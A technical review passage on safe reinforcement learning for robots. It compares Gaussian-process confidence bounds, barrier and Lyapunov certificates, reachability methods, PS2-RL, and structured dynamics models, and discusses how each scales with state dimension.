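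The experiment used a simulated pendulum with two state dimensions. The physics model understated the pendulum's mass and omitted friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum had never fallen.

However, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because they found the theoretical value too conservative. A β of 2 gives about 95% coverage at a single state for a Gaussian prediction of one variable. The researchers acknowledge that the condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, not for all states together. The experiment shows that the method can work in two dimensions, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

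### Planning with ellipsoids

A Lyapunov check uses one-step predictions, but planning requires a confidence region for every step of the plan. The SafeMPC algorithm of Koller and colleagues plans much like Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter, and every plan ends in a known safe set.

SafeMPC encloses the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid:

1. Begin with the current state, which is a single point.
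2. Move and stretch the ellipsoid according to the physics model, linearised at its centre.
3. Add a box to cover everything that the linear model misses. Its half-width in each variable is βσ + L₁r²/2 + L₂r, where r is the ellipsoid's radius, L₁ limits how quickly the slope of the physics model changes, and L₂ limits the slope of its error.
4. Enclose the box in an ellipsoid, enclose the sum of the two ellipsoids in a third, and repeat from step 2.

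If the bound holds, these ellipsoids contain the true trajectory at every step. The system is then safe for its whole operating time with probability at least 1 − δ.

The fourth step depends on dimension because an ellipsoid that encloses a box must be wider than the box by a factor of the square root of the state dimension. If the physics model neither stretches nor shrinks the ellipsoid, L₁ is negligible, L₂ is 0.1 and σ is the same everywhere, then the radius after five steps is about 9βσ in two dimensions and 46βσ in 17. Koller and colleagues counteract this growth by including feedback in the plan, which steers the system back towards the centre of the ellipsoid.

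They tested the algorithm on a pendulum, again with two state dimensions and β fixed at 2, starting from 25 measurements. With one-step plans, the learner could move only one step outside the known safe set and soon stopped gaining information. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the final ellipsoid was at first too large for effective exploration. Uncertainty over a few steps therefore limited the learner even in two dimensions.

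In an extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) add a cart-pole task. The controller plans a longer trajectory for reward alongside the safe return path and requires both to begin with the same action. They report that the return path was important for avoiding crashes. This version also fixed β at 2.

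### A shield tested in up to 11 dimensions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tested a Gaussian process on a larger system. Its *shield*, or safety filter, predicts what would happen if the learned policy chose one action and a linear backup controller then took over. It allows the action only if the system would stay within its limits and reach a set where the backup controller can keep it safe. Otherwise, the backup controller acts immediately.

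The shield approximates the distribution of each future state with a Gaussian and calculates the mean and covariance directly. Checking the same predictions by simulation would take about 46,000 samples per decision to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴.

If each decision has a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 90%. This guarantee requires calibrated Gaussian processes, a negligible error from the Gaussian approximation, and a backup controller with a known safe set. (The paper gives 10⁻⁵ as the tolerance for its table of results, but the bounds in the table match 10⁻⁴.)

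The ellipsoids are also too small, because the shield sets their radius from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. By the chi-squared distribution, an ellipsoid of that radius contains a Gaussian state with probability 99.2% in four dimensions and 76% in 11. The effect on safety may be much smaller, because a state can leave the ellipsoid without crossing a limit. For a single limit on one variable, the chance of crossing it at a given step is still at most 10⁻⁴. The error matters more when there are many limits or the terminal set has a complicated shape.

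Goodall and Belardinelli tested a shielded learner and other methods on ten tasks: two with a cart and pole, one with a car in a valley, four with obstacles, two on roads, and one with the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They ran each task five times. At the end of training, the shielded learner had no violations in any task. Among the methods without violations, it had the highest return in seven tasks, including two ties. In a cart-pole task that rewarded movement, its return was 31, while PPO-Lag, which limits expected cost, had a return of 171 but was safe only 81% of the time.

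Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated. The shield therefore does not meet Luo and Ma's goal of zero violations during training, and its guarantee does not apply in this early period, when a learner most needs it.

The Hopper has 11 observed quantities and three motors, so a Gaussian process for it has 14 inputs. The shield kept it safe in every run, but only by intervening at every step. Its return of 1,000 was the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. The result therefore demonstrates the backup controller rather than the confidence regions. Goodall and Belardinelli designed that controller by linearising the simulator's own dynamics, and they attribute the difficulty to its small safe set. They describe finding larger safe sets for systems with ground contact as an open challenge.

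### When the kernel or the norm bound is wrong

The guarantee depends on the kernel and on B, the assumed bound on the norm of f, and data cannot confirm either. A narrow bump between the recorded inputs increases the norm of f but does not affect the measurements. Suppose the designer sets B = 1, but f has a bump of height 3 where there are no data. The process predicts zero there with σ = 1. If the noise is small, the error bound is only slightly above 1, while the true error is 3.

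With the wrong kernel, there may be no finite norm bound B. Functions with a finite norm under a smooth kernel cannot jump, which is a serious difficulty for walking robots because their velocity changes almost instantly when a foot hits the ground. The squared-exponential kernel also excludes functions with kinks. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in a system with jumps, a slight change of policy can drastically change behaviour.

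Longer lengthscales seem to offer a way around the dimension problem. If every input is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and ℓ = 1, two random points have a typical squared distance of d/6 and a squared-exponential kernel value of about exp(−d/12), which is 0.66 with five inputs and 0.15 with 23. A single accurate measurement then removes about 43% of the variance at a typical point with five inputs, but only 2% with 23. Increasing ℓ in proportion to √d, to about 2.1 for 23 inputs, would bring the reduction back to 43%.

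This requires a stronger assumption about f, which must now vary more slowly in every direction. If f is a bump of height 1 with the shape of a squared-exponential kernel, but 20% narrower than the kernel the designer chose, its norm is 1.6 with five inputs and 8.9 with 23. If the bump is more than about 29% narrower, its norm is infinite in any dimension. Slightly overestimating the lengthscale therefore becomes more dangerous as the number of inputs grows.

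A more selective remedy is to give each input its own lengthscale. If a variable hardly affects f, a long lengthscale removes it from the problem. Goodall and Belardinelli fit their lengthscales to the data. However, the theorem assumes a kernel chosen in advance, so fitting it introduces an error that β does not cover.

An additive kernel instead treats f as a sum of functions that each depend on only a few inputs. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* notes that γ grows more slowly than n for such kernels too. If each of the Walker's 23 inputs contributed separately, γ would be roughly the sum of 23 one-input gains, which would reduce the Matérn figure from 76,000 to about 1,750. The confidence region would also shrink with more data.

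Real dynamics can rarely be written as a sum of one-input functions. Even for the cart and pole, the effect of a push on the pole depends on the pole's angle. Including all 253 pairs of the Walker's inputs would allow for such interactions, but the same calculation gives a gain of about 68,000, hardly less than before, although it would grow much more slowly with further data. An additive kernel helps most when the designer already knows which few variables interact.

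### The cost of large datasets

High-dimensional systems need more data, but the memory and computing time required by an exact Gaussian process grow quickly as data accumulate. For half a million transitions, the matrix K alone would take up two terabytes at double precision, and each state variable with its own kernel needs its own matrix. In their 2019 experiments, Koller and colleagues kept only the 150 most informative measurements. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so going from 150 to half a million would multiply it by about 37 billion.

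Sparse approximations reduce computation by summarising the data with a much smaller set of artificial inputs. Goodall and Belardinelli use them to train on large datasets. The bound applies to the exact process, and an approximation can change both μ and σ. Vakili and colleagues cite sparse methods with proven guarantees for optimisation problems, so sparse approximations can in principle have such bounds, but each one needs its own proof. Ensembles avoid computation that grows cubically with the size of the dataset, but they lose the bound.

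Goodall and Belardinelli expect computation to become demanding above about 20 state dimensions, even with sparse approximations. They suggest deep kernel learning, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before the kernel compares them. However, the proof requires the designer to specify the kernel in advance, which would no longer be possible because the network would have to learn its transformation from data.

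## Computing and checking certificates in many dimensions

Certifying a large system is hard even when the dynamics T are known exactly, because a barrier certificate must meet its condition at every state in the certified set, and covering that set takes far more computation as the state gains dimensions. Some methods for large systems avoid this computation by proving less. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and merely empirical evidence of safety, and certification methods provide all three.

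### The cost of a grid

The most direct way to compute the reachability value function is to store its value at each point of a grid and apply its equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. With 100 points per axis, the cart and pole needs 10⁸ points and a ten-dimensional system needs 10²⁰. The table assumes eight bytes per point and a computer that updates a billion points per second.

| State dimension | Grid points | Memory | Time to update every point once |
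| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes | 10 microseconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 0.8 gigabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 800 million terabytes | 3,200 years |
| 17 | 10³⁴ | 8 × 10²² terabytes | 3 × 10¹⁷ years |

Searching for the best action can add a second exponential factor, according to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). Trying ten values for each of the Walker's six torques means testing a million actions at every grid point. According to the same textbook, a robot arm usually has at least two state variables per joint, so an arm with six joints usually has at least 12.

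*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) and *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Xinyu Wang, master's thesis, 2023) both put the practical limit at about five dimensions.

Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid check requires a Lyapunov function to fall by Lτ in a single step, where τ is the largest distance from a state to its nearest grid point. The required fall also grows with the dimension, because τ does. If every variable runs from 0 to 1 and the points are 0.01 apart, τ is 0.01 in four dimensions and 0.016 in ten, and the ten-dimensional grid has 10¹² times as many points. A coarser ten-dimensional grid with ten points per axis would have only 10¹⁰ points, but the function would have to fall by about 0.16L.

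### Splitting the system into parts

Chen and Tomlin showed how to reconstruct the exact solution for a large system from solutions for its parts, provided that the parts do not affect each other and the dynamics do not change over time. Suppose a vehicle has a position and a velocity along each of three axes. If each axis has its own motor and does not influence the others, three two-dimensional grids with 30,000 points in total can replace one grid with 10¹² points. If each safety limit also concerns only one axis, a state is viable exactly when all three of its parts are.

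The cart and pole do not meet these conditions, because one motor controls both. Suppose the cart is near the right-hand end of the track and the pole is leaning to the right. Keeping the pole up takes a push to the right, but keeping the cart on the track takes a push to the left, so no push can do both, even though each might be recoverable alone. The joints of a walking robot also affect one another. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) notes that grid methods often remain intractable for coupled systems, despite work on decomposition.

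Another way to avoid a grid is to describe the safe set with a fixed type of shape, such as a polytope (a shape with flat faces). According to Xinyu Wang, this gives conservative sets, and some versions also replace the nonlinear dynamics with a linear approximation.

### Sums of squares

Sum-of-squares programming can prove that a condition holds at every state without checking states one by one, because a sum of squares is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive for every x. To find such proofs automatically, the designer writes a polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists products of the state variables up to a chosen degree. An optimiser searches for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. If the dynamics and the barrier function are polynomial, the barrier condition is too, and the method can also help find the barrier function's coefficients.

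The cost depends on the length of z. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a two-dimensional test system with quadratic dynamics that reportedly has no barrier function of this kind below degree 6. A barrier function of degree 6 gives a barrier condition of degree 7, so z must include products up to degree 4. It then has 15 entries for two state variables, 1,001 for ten and 5,985 for the Walker's 17. For the Walker, Q has about 18 million separate entries. For a fixed degree, these numbers grow much more slowly with the number of state variables than the size of a grid does, but Dawson and colleagues report that the cost grows exponentially with the degree.

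The method also needs polynomial dynamics. This excludes the abrupt contacts of a walking robot, and a neural dynamics model would first need a polynomial approximation, which adds its own error. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, because a search with higher-degree polynomials might succeed and some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

### Checking a neural barrier function region by region

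Neural barrier functions can take more varied shapes and do not need polynomial dynamics. However, training tests them only at sampled states. To cover the rest, Vertovec and colleagues calculate bounds that hold over whole regions. They work in continuous time, where the barrier condition limits how fast h may fall, with a limit that shrinks to zero as h does. Their procedure combines *bound propagation* through the network with *branch and bound*, which splits any region it cannot decide:

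1. Divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
2. In each simplex, enclose every activation function between two straight lines. Combine these lines layer by layer to obtain bounds on h and its gradient, and bound the known dynamics with a linear approximation and its largest error.
3. Certify the simplex if the condition holds even in the worst case that the bounds allow. Reject the barrier function if the condition fails even in the best case.
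4. If neither applies, split the simplex along its longest edge and check both halves.

Splitting works because halving an interval cuts the gap between a smooth curve and its enclosing lines to about a quarter. If the procedure certifies every simplex, the barrier condition holds at every state in the region checked.

Vertovec and colleagues tested systems with two state dimensions and a cart-and-pole system with four. Their quickest check took 1.7 seconds for 1,432 regions, while an older type of exhaustive solver needed more than ten minutes for the same network. The slowest check, evidently the cart and pole, took 36 minutes for about 3 million regions on an old graphics card. The cart-and-pole task was still simpler than Luo and Ma's, because the safety limit applied only to the cart's position. The check also covered only pole angles of up to 30 degrees from vertical.

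If each additional dimension multiplied the number of regions by ten, a ten-dimensional system would need 3 trillion regions, which would take nearly 70 years to check at the same speed. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in under a month, but three more dimensions would bring the time back to nearly 70 years. This is only a rough extrapolation, because the number of regions also depends on the barrier function. Most of the splitting took place where h or its condition was close to zero, so a function that meets the condition by a wide margin takes less computation to check.

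Xinyu Wang put a similar check inside the training loop and drew new training data from the regions that failed it. Wang tested the method on a pendulum and a two-dimensional navigation task.

The same technique can also bound a dynamics model that is a neural network. The designer would then widen the bounds by the model's error. Splitting reduces the slack in the bounds but not the model error, so more computation cannot certify a state where the condition holds by a smaller margin than that error requires.

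### Why finding no counterexample is not a proof

CRABS searches for violations instead of checking every region. A violation proves that the barrier function is invalid, but the search can't rule out violations at states it did not visit.

Suppose the only violations lie in a box that spans a tenth of each variable's range. If CRABS placed its 10,000 candidate states at random, the chance of at least one landing in the box would be 63% in four dimensions, but only about one in a million in ten dimensions. CRABS also moves its candidates uphill, which helps greatly if the surrounding states slope towards the violation, but much less if the violation is a narrow spike on flat ground. Training can make this worse by removing only the violations that the search finds.

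### Learning the reachability value function

A neural network can also replace the grid in reachability analysis. Xinyu Wang describes two approaches: training a network on large amounts of data to approximate the value function, and learning the value function together with a policy through reinforcement learning. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys this field. In these methods, the network satisfies the reachability equation only approximately.

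Small errors can accumulate. Let V̂ be the learned value function, and suppose it satisfies the equation to within ε at every state. Some action then leads to a next state where V̂ is at most ε lower, and the current safety margin l(s) is at least V̂(s) − ε. After k steps, the guaranteed margin is therefore

l(s_k) ≥ V̂(s₀) − (k + 1)ε.

In Move, l never exceeds 0.2. An error of 0.0002 per step could use up that whole margin in a 1,000-step episode, so V̂ would certify almost nothing over a full episode.

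The designer can instead treat V̂ as a candidate barrier function. V̂ then does not have to solve the equation accurately, as long as every state with V̂ ≥ 0 is safe and has an action that leads to another such state. Proving this requires an exhaustive check over all states with V̂ ≥ 0, which is again difficult in many dimensions.

### Guarantees that allow exceptions

Sampling methods bound the probability of a violation rather than ruling one out at every state. In *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) note that methods that sample pairs of current and next states from across the state space need exponentially more data as the dimension grows. They instead sample whole trajectories, with starting states drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

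In a simpler case, the designer fixes a certificate, then tests it on N new trajectories and finds no violation. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that another trajectory violates the certificate's conditions is then at most about ln(1/β)/N. Showing with 99% confidence that this probability is at most 0.1% takes about 4,600 trajectories, whatever the state dimension.

Rickard and colleagues train the certificate on the same trajectories that support the guarantee, so their bound also depends on how many of those trajectories the training algorithm needs to reproduce the certificate. If it needs k of the N trajectories, the bound is at least k/N. The state dimension does not appear in the formula, but k may be larger for a complicated system.

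A region with a small probability can still be wide. If starting states are spread evenly over the state space, a box containing 0.1% of the probability spans 18% of each variable's range in four dimensions and 50% in ten. So the system could have a wide region of bad starting states and still meet the guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only for the chosen starting distribution, a fixed time horizon and fixed closed-loop dynamics. CRABS changes its policy every round, so it would need new trajectories each time. Rickard and colleagues also use a dense grid of points for the conditions on starting and unsafe states, and the computation for this part does grow exponentially with dimension. A barrier function built like the one in CRABS would largely avoid this computation, because its form already satisfies those conditions.

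### PS2-RL and safe sets defined by simulation

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, which certifies a small set and then extends it by simulating the known dynamics, instead of certifying the whole safe set in advance. PS2-RL builds on *backup control barrier functions*, which extend a small certified set in the same way, using a backup policy that the designer usually writes by hand.

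The small set, called the *base set*, surrounds an equilibrium such as a quadrotor hovering in place. The dynamics are almost linear there, so a linear controller can bring the system back, and a quadratic Lyapunov function can certify an ellipsoid around the equilibrium. This function needs only a small matrix and no grid. The ellipsoid must be small enough that it contains no unsafe states, the controller stays within the motors' limits, and the Lyapunov function decreases despite the nonlinear part of the dynamics.

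Outside the base set, PS2-RL uses a learned backup policy. During training, this policy receives a reward of β^N if it reaches the base set safely after N steps, and no reward if it fails or never arrives. Since β is slightly below 1, the policy learns to arrive safely and as quickly as possible.

The certified set then contains every state from which the backup policy reaches the base set within a time T without passing through an unsafe state. PS2-RL never computes this set as a whole. To test a state, it simulates the backup policy from there and calculates

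h(s) = min { smallest safety margin along the path, base-set margin at the end of the path }.

If h(s) ≥ 0, the system can follow the backup policy into the base set, where the linear controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The learned policy needs no certificate of its own. If it is poor, fewer simulated paths succeed and the certified set is smaller, but every state in the certified set still has a safe path to the base set.

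A learned backup policy might also help with Goodall and Belardinelli's Hopper, where the linear backup controller's safe set was too small.

PS2-RL next trains a second policy for the task. At each step, a final layer replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the system in the certified set. To find it, the layer computes how the action would change the margins along the backup path, then solves a small optimisation problem. This problem always has a solution because the backup policy's action satisfies the constraints. The layer is also active during training, so the task policy learns to work within its limits.

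The main computation that depends on the state dimension n is calculating how the simulated path responds to changes in its starting state. The amount of computation grows as n³, so going from 10 to 45 state variables would multiply it by about 91, compared with 10⁷⁰ for a grid with 100 points per axis.

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, covering position, velocity and orientation. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop while flipping through 360 degrees. The top of the loop was at 3.5 metres, half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. The backup simulation covered two seconds, or 100 steps. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested each run on 1,000 episodes of about two seconds.

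| Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PS2-RL, learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding, which switches to a recovery policy | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Control barrier function that adjusts only thrust | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Soft actor-critic with a high penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

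The learned backup policy more than halved the position error because it could recover from more states. Yun and colleagues could not check recovery on a grid in ten dimensions, so they measured it on states sampled around the manoeuvre. The learned policy recovered from 84% of them and the hand-designed one from 60%. Near the ceiling, the recovery rates were 69% and 36%.

In other tests, removing the safety layer from the trained policy made every episode unsafe. Adding it only after training kept every episode safe, but tracking was more than 40% worse. With two side walls as well as the ceiling, PS2-RL was still safe in every episode and had a position error of 0.74 metres. Choosing an action took less than a millisecond in both versions of the task.

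Yun and colleagues also tested PS2-RL on a vehicle with three state variables, few enough to check the results against a grid method. At one speed, and with a longer backup simulation, PS2-RL's certified set covered 98% of the viable states the grid method found. In a separate lane-keeping test, PS2-RL had a typical sideways error of 0.53 metres, compared with 1.75 metres for a barrier function found by sum-of-squares programming. Both methods kept the vehicle in the lane in every episode.

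These results show that a certificate can be practical in ten dimensions when the dynamics are known. The proof assumes that the system starts in the certified set and that the safety constraints hold between the times when PS2-RL checks them. All the experiments were in simulation.

### What would change with learned dynamics

PS2-RL avoids using a grid, whose size grows exponentially with dimension, but its quadrotor certificate depends on 100 consecutive predictions, while the CRABS certificate depends on only one. Under the earlier rollout bound, a one-step error of ε could grow to 100ε if the Lipschitz constant L is 1, and to about 138,000ε if L is 1.1. If the backup policy brings nearby paths together, so that L is 0.9, the error stays below 10ε. PS2-RL rewards the policy for arriving quickly, which does not necessarily bring nearby paths together.

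With a learned model, certifying a state would require every path consistent with the model's confidence regions, not just one simulated path, to stay safe and end in the base set. The linear controller would also have to keep the system in the base set under all dynamics within those regions. Both requirements would shrink the certified set, and the guarantee would still depend on the confidence regions containing the true dynamics.

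The safety layer also needs the model's derivatives to be accurate, because it uses them to calculate how a change in the action affects the path. A model can predict states well and still have inaccurate derivatives. For example, a prediction error of 0.001 sin(1000a), where a is the action, never exceeds 0.001, but its derivative can be as large as 1.

Training the backup policy would also become harder. Its training episodes include failures, so avoiding real violations would require training it inside the learned model. That training could favour routes that reach the base set safely in the model but not in the real system.

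Yun and colleagues suggest that PS2-RL could use a differentiable simulator in place of explicit equations. The constraints would then be local approximations, so the team proposes adding safety margins or keeping actions close to the backup policy's choice. They leave this version and uncertain dynamics to future work, and they expect the main obstacle to be getting a model that is accurate enough throughout the backup simulation.

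## More accurate models through structure and training

Luo and Ma suggested better dynamics models as one way to overcome the difficulty they had in higher dimensions. CRABS learns everything about the dynamics from data, including facts an engineer could write down, such as the effect of gravity on the pole. A model with such facts built in has less to learn. Training the model for the long predictions that a planner needs can also help. Both approaches keep the original state variables, unlike latent models, which compress them.

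### A known model plus a residual

Engineers can usually derive an approximate model f̂ from a robot's masses and dimensions. A *residual model* keeps f̂ and learns only a correction d:

s′ = f̂(s, a) + d(s, a).

This approach assumes that d is easier to learn than the full dynamics T. d has as many inputs as T, so the exponent in the minimax rate stays the same, but the error can be much lower. For deterministic dynamics with β = 1, the worst-case error is proportional to the function's steepest slope. If d is a tenth as steep as T, the same amount of data gives a tenth of the worst-case error. Getting the same reduction by learning T from more data would take 10⁵ times as many transitions for the cart and pole, and 10²³ times as many for the Walker.

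For a robot with positions q, the equation of motion separates the known part from the unknown part:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) = Bτ + τᵉ.

Here M is the mass matrix, C covers Coriolis and centrifugal effects, G is gravity, and B maps the motor torques τ to the joints. τᵉ contains everything else, mainly friction and contact with the ground. In *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024) calculated the known terms from the robot's design and trained an ensemble to predict only τᵉ. Their four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1 with 36 observed quantities, learned to walk from scratch in 18,000 real-world time steps. It reached 0.98 metres per second on hard ground and 0.53 on memory foam.

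The models were trained in simulation on three minutes of data, and the friction and stiffness of the ground were then reduced by a quarter. Over 20-step rollouts, the residual model was much more accurate than unstructured networks. However, learning from little data did not make training safe, because the real robot often fell during the first minute and a half.

Subtracting the known mechanics also leaves the abrupt foot contacts in τᵉ, and they are as hard to predict as before. Levy and colleagues found that their predicted forces looked like smoothed versions of the measured ones. This smoothing may help a policy learn, but it removes the force peaks, where a safety certificate can fail.

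### Dynamics linear in the action

A *control-affine* model assumes that, in any given state, the next state depends linearly on the action, apart from a constant:

s′ = f(s) + g(s)a.

The equation of motion supports this assumption, because acceleration is linear in the motor torques if τᵉ does not depend on them. The model needs more functions, but none takes the action as an input, so each function for the Walker has 17 inputs instead of 23. Halving the error at β = 1 then takes about 520,000 times as much data, instead of 34 million times. This form also makes it easier to solve for a safe action, which is why many barrier methods use it.

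Zhou, Zhang and colleagues use this form for both the nominal model and the residual in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026). They build the residual from sines and cosines of random combinations of the state variables and fit only the weights. The matrix they must invert grows with the number of features, not the number of transitions, which avoids the main computational problem of Gaussian processes. They tested the method on a simulated cart-pole and quadrotor.

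They criticise earlier methods for assuming that the effect of the action is fully known, so that the residual depends only on the state. Suppose a designer believes that a cart weighs 1 kilogram, but it weighs 1.25. The nominal model predicts that a push of 10 newtons for 0.02 seconds will change the cart's speed by 0.20 metres per second, but the true change is 0.16. The error is 0.04 metres per second, and its sign depends on the direction of the push. If the data contain pushes to the left and right equally often in every state, the best state-only residual is zero.

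More data will not correct this error, and all five networks in an ensemble will predict zero. When the cart brakes from 2 metres per second, the model predicts that it will stop in 0.20 metres, but it needs 0.25. In Move, the extra 0.05 metres could take the cart past its limit. A residual that includes the action would remove the error.

The control-affine assumption can fail too. A motor has a maximum torque, and a foot slips once the force on it exceeds the available friction. Even without these effects, the linear form is only approximate over a time step, because the state changes during the step.

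### Networks based on mechanics and symmetry

If the mass matrix is unknown, a *Lagrangian neural network* can learn it. The Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy, ½q̇ᵀM(q)q̇ − V(q), and the equation of motion follows from it by differentiation. Kotecha, Shirwatkar and Kolathaya (2026), in *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds*, applied this to a Go1 with 36 state variables:

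M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) = Bu + H(q, q̇),

where u is the motor torques and H the external forces. Networks learn M, V and H, while C and G follow from M and V. The networks for M and V need only the 18 position variables as inputs, whereas an unstructured model needs all 36 state variables and 12 torques. Writing M as YYᵀ plus a small multiple of the identity matrix ensures that kinetic energy is never negative.

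The external forces H still depend on all 36 state variables, so the savings do not extend to ground contact. The equation also assumes that position and velocity determine the contact force. But if the motors press a rigid foot harder against the ground, the ground pushes back harder at the same position and velocity, and H cannot represent that difference.

Over 60 million simulated steps, the Lagrangian models reached a lower training loss than an unstructured network. Their errors also grew less over long rollouts, but this comparison is not exact because Kotecha and colleagues measured each model's error in its own state variables. They also tried a simpler Lagrangian model that treated the whole robot as one rigid body. A controller using this model did almost as well as the others on flat ground but failed on stairs 14 and 16 centimetres high.

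Symmetry is another source of structure. If R shifts the robot or turns it about the vertical, and its surroundings move with it, then

T(Rs, a) = R T(s, a).

*Neural Robot Dynamics* (Xu, Heiden and colleagues, 2025) builds in this symmetry by describing the state in the robot's own frame of reference and supplying nearby contact points as separate inputs. This removes four variables, the robot's position and heading, so halving the worst-case error takes one-sixteenth as much data. The method assumes that the contact inputs capture everything relevant about the surroundings, so an unrecorded patch of ice would break the symmetry.

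Xu and colleagues trained a separate model for each robot on 10 million random transitions. With the motors off, the average error in the pole's angle was 0.0004 radians after 100 steps and 0.075 after 1,000. For Ant, a four-legged robot with 14 degrees of freedom, the average error after 500 steps was 5.7 centimetres in position and 0.095 radians in orientation. They did not test humanoids, and they warn that random sampling may become ineffective as the state dimension grows.

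### One model shared by every link

A graph model treats a robot as a set of parts joined by connections and applies the same learned functions to every part. For part i, one simple version is

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + φ(sᵢ, aᵢ, Σⱼ ψ(sᵢ, sⱼ)),

where the sum covers the parts connected to i. It assumes that all parts follow the same rule and that only neighbours affect each other within one step.

One example is a chain of identical links with flexible couplings, where each link has an angle, a speed and a motor. A model of the whole chain has three inputs and two outputs per link. A shared local model needs only seven inputs: the link's own state and action, and the states of its two neighbours. At either end of the chain, zeros replace the missing neighbour's state. The table compares linear models and networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. For simplicity, the local network receives the seven inputs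 directly. The last column uses the worst-case rate for noisy data with β = 1.

| Model | Inputs | Linear coefficients | Network parameters | Data needed to halve error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole chain, 5 links | 15 | 150 | 72,458 | 130,000 times |
| Whole chain, 10 links | 30 | 600 | 78,868 | 4 billion times |
| Whole chain, 20 links | 60 | 2,400 | 91,688 | 5 × 10¹⁸ times |
| Shared local model, any length | 7 | 14 | 68,354 | 512 times |

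The networks have similar numbers of parameters because most parameters are in the hidden layers. The local model's main advantage is that it has fewer inputs. Each recorded step of a ten-link chain also gives it ten training examples, although these are not independent.

The locality assumption is false for most robot arms, because their links are rigid and a torque at one joint generally accelerates every link at once. A graph model can pass information along the chain in several rounds before predicting, but a ten-link chain needs nine rounds to connect its ends. Each link's prediction then depends on all 30 inputs again, though the parameters are still shared. Sharing parameters can also cause errors if one joint is worn, because data from the nine healthy joints dominate the fit. The models in an ensemble can then all make the same wrong prediction for the worn joint.

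According to Xu and colleagues, earlier graph models of jointed robots mostly covered two-dimensional systems or motion without contact. On real recordings of a tossed cube, their model had an average position error of 1.8 centimetres after fine-tuning, compared with 3.2 for a published graph model and 3.6 for a conventional simulator. The cube has no joints, so this comparison does not test sharing across links.

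### Training on rollouts

One-step training, also called *teacher forcing*, gives the model a recorded state and asks for the next one. During a rollout, however, the model receives its own slightly wrong predictions, which it never saw in training. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, therefore train on rollouts. In simplified form, their loss is

(1/N) Σₖ αᵏ × error(ŝₜ₊ₖ, sₜ₊ₖ), for k = 1 to N,

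where each prediction ŝ feeds into the next one and α sets the weight of later steps. Setting N = 1 gives one-step training. A larger N teaches the model to correct its own errors, but training takes longer because the steps must run in sequence.

The Robotic World Model is a recurrent network that takes the last 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, as input and predicts the next eight, feeding each prediction back in as input. At each step, it predicts a mean and standard deviation for every observed quantity, and it also predicts contacts. Its rollout errors were lower than those of several other types of network trained to predict one step at a time. But one of those, a recurrent latent model, did about as well once Li and colleagues trained it on rollouts too, so much of the gain came from the training method.

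Singh also tested the training method on the ten ANYmal D episodes, holding out each in turn. After 368 steps, one-step training gave 5.9 times the error of rollout training, and rollout training was better on all ten episodes. For a single step, one-step training was slightly better on average, but it was better on only six of the ten episodes.

The better training method therefore depends on whether the certificate uses rollouts, as in PS2-RL, or single steps, as in CRABS. Rollout training would not obviously help CRABS and might make its predictions slightly worse.

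Rollout training is not always necessary for stable rollouts. Xu and colleagues trained their cart-pole model on one-step predictions, with ten past steps as input and normalised outputs, and it stayed accurate for hundreds of steps. Levy and colleagues found that a four-step loss led to better policies with their residual model but made little difference with unstructured networks.

### Policies trained in the Robotic World Model

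Li and colleagues used their model as a simulator for two robots. It predicts 45 quantities for ANYmal D and 96 for the Unitree G1, a humanoid. They trained policies in 100-step rollouts of the model with PPO, a standard algorithm, and then ran the policies on the real robots without further training.

The world model needed 6 million transitions for pretraining, while PPO in a conventional simulator needed 250 million. At 50 steps per second, that is about 33 hours of robot time compared with 58 days. Both policies had a tracking reward of 0.90 on the real robot. Training took 55 minutes in total with the world model and 10 minutes with ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still falls short of well-tuned policies trained in accurate simulators.

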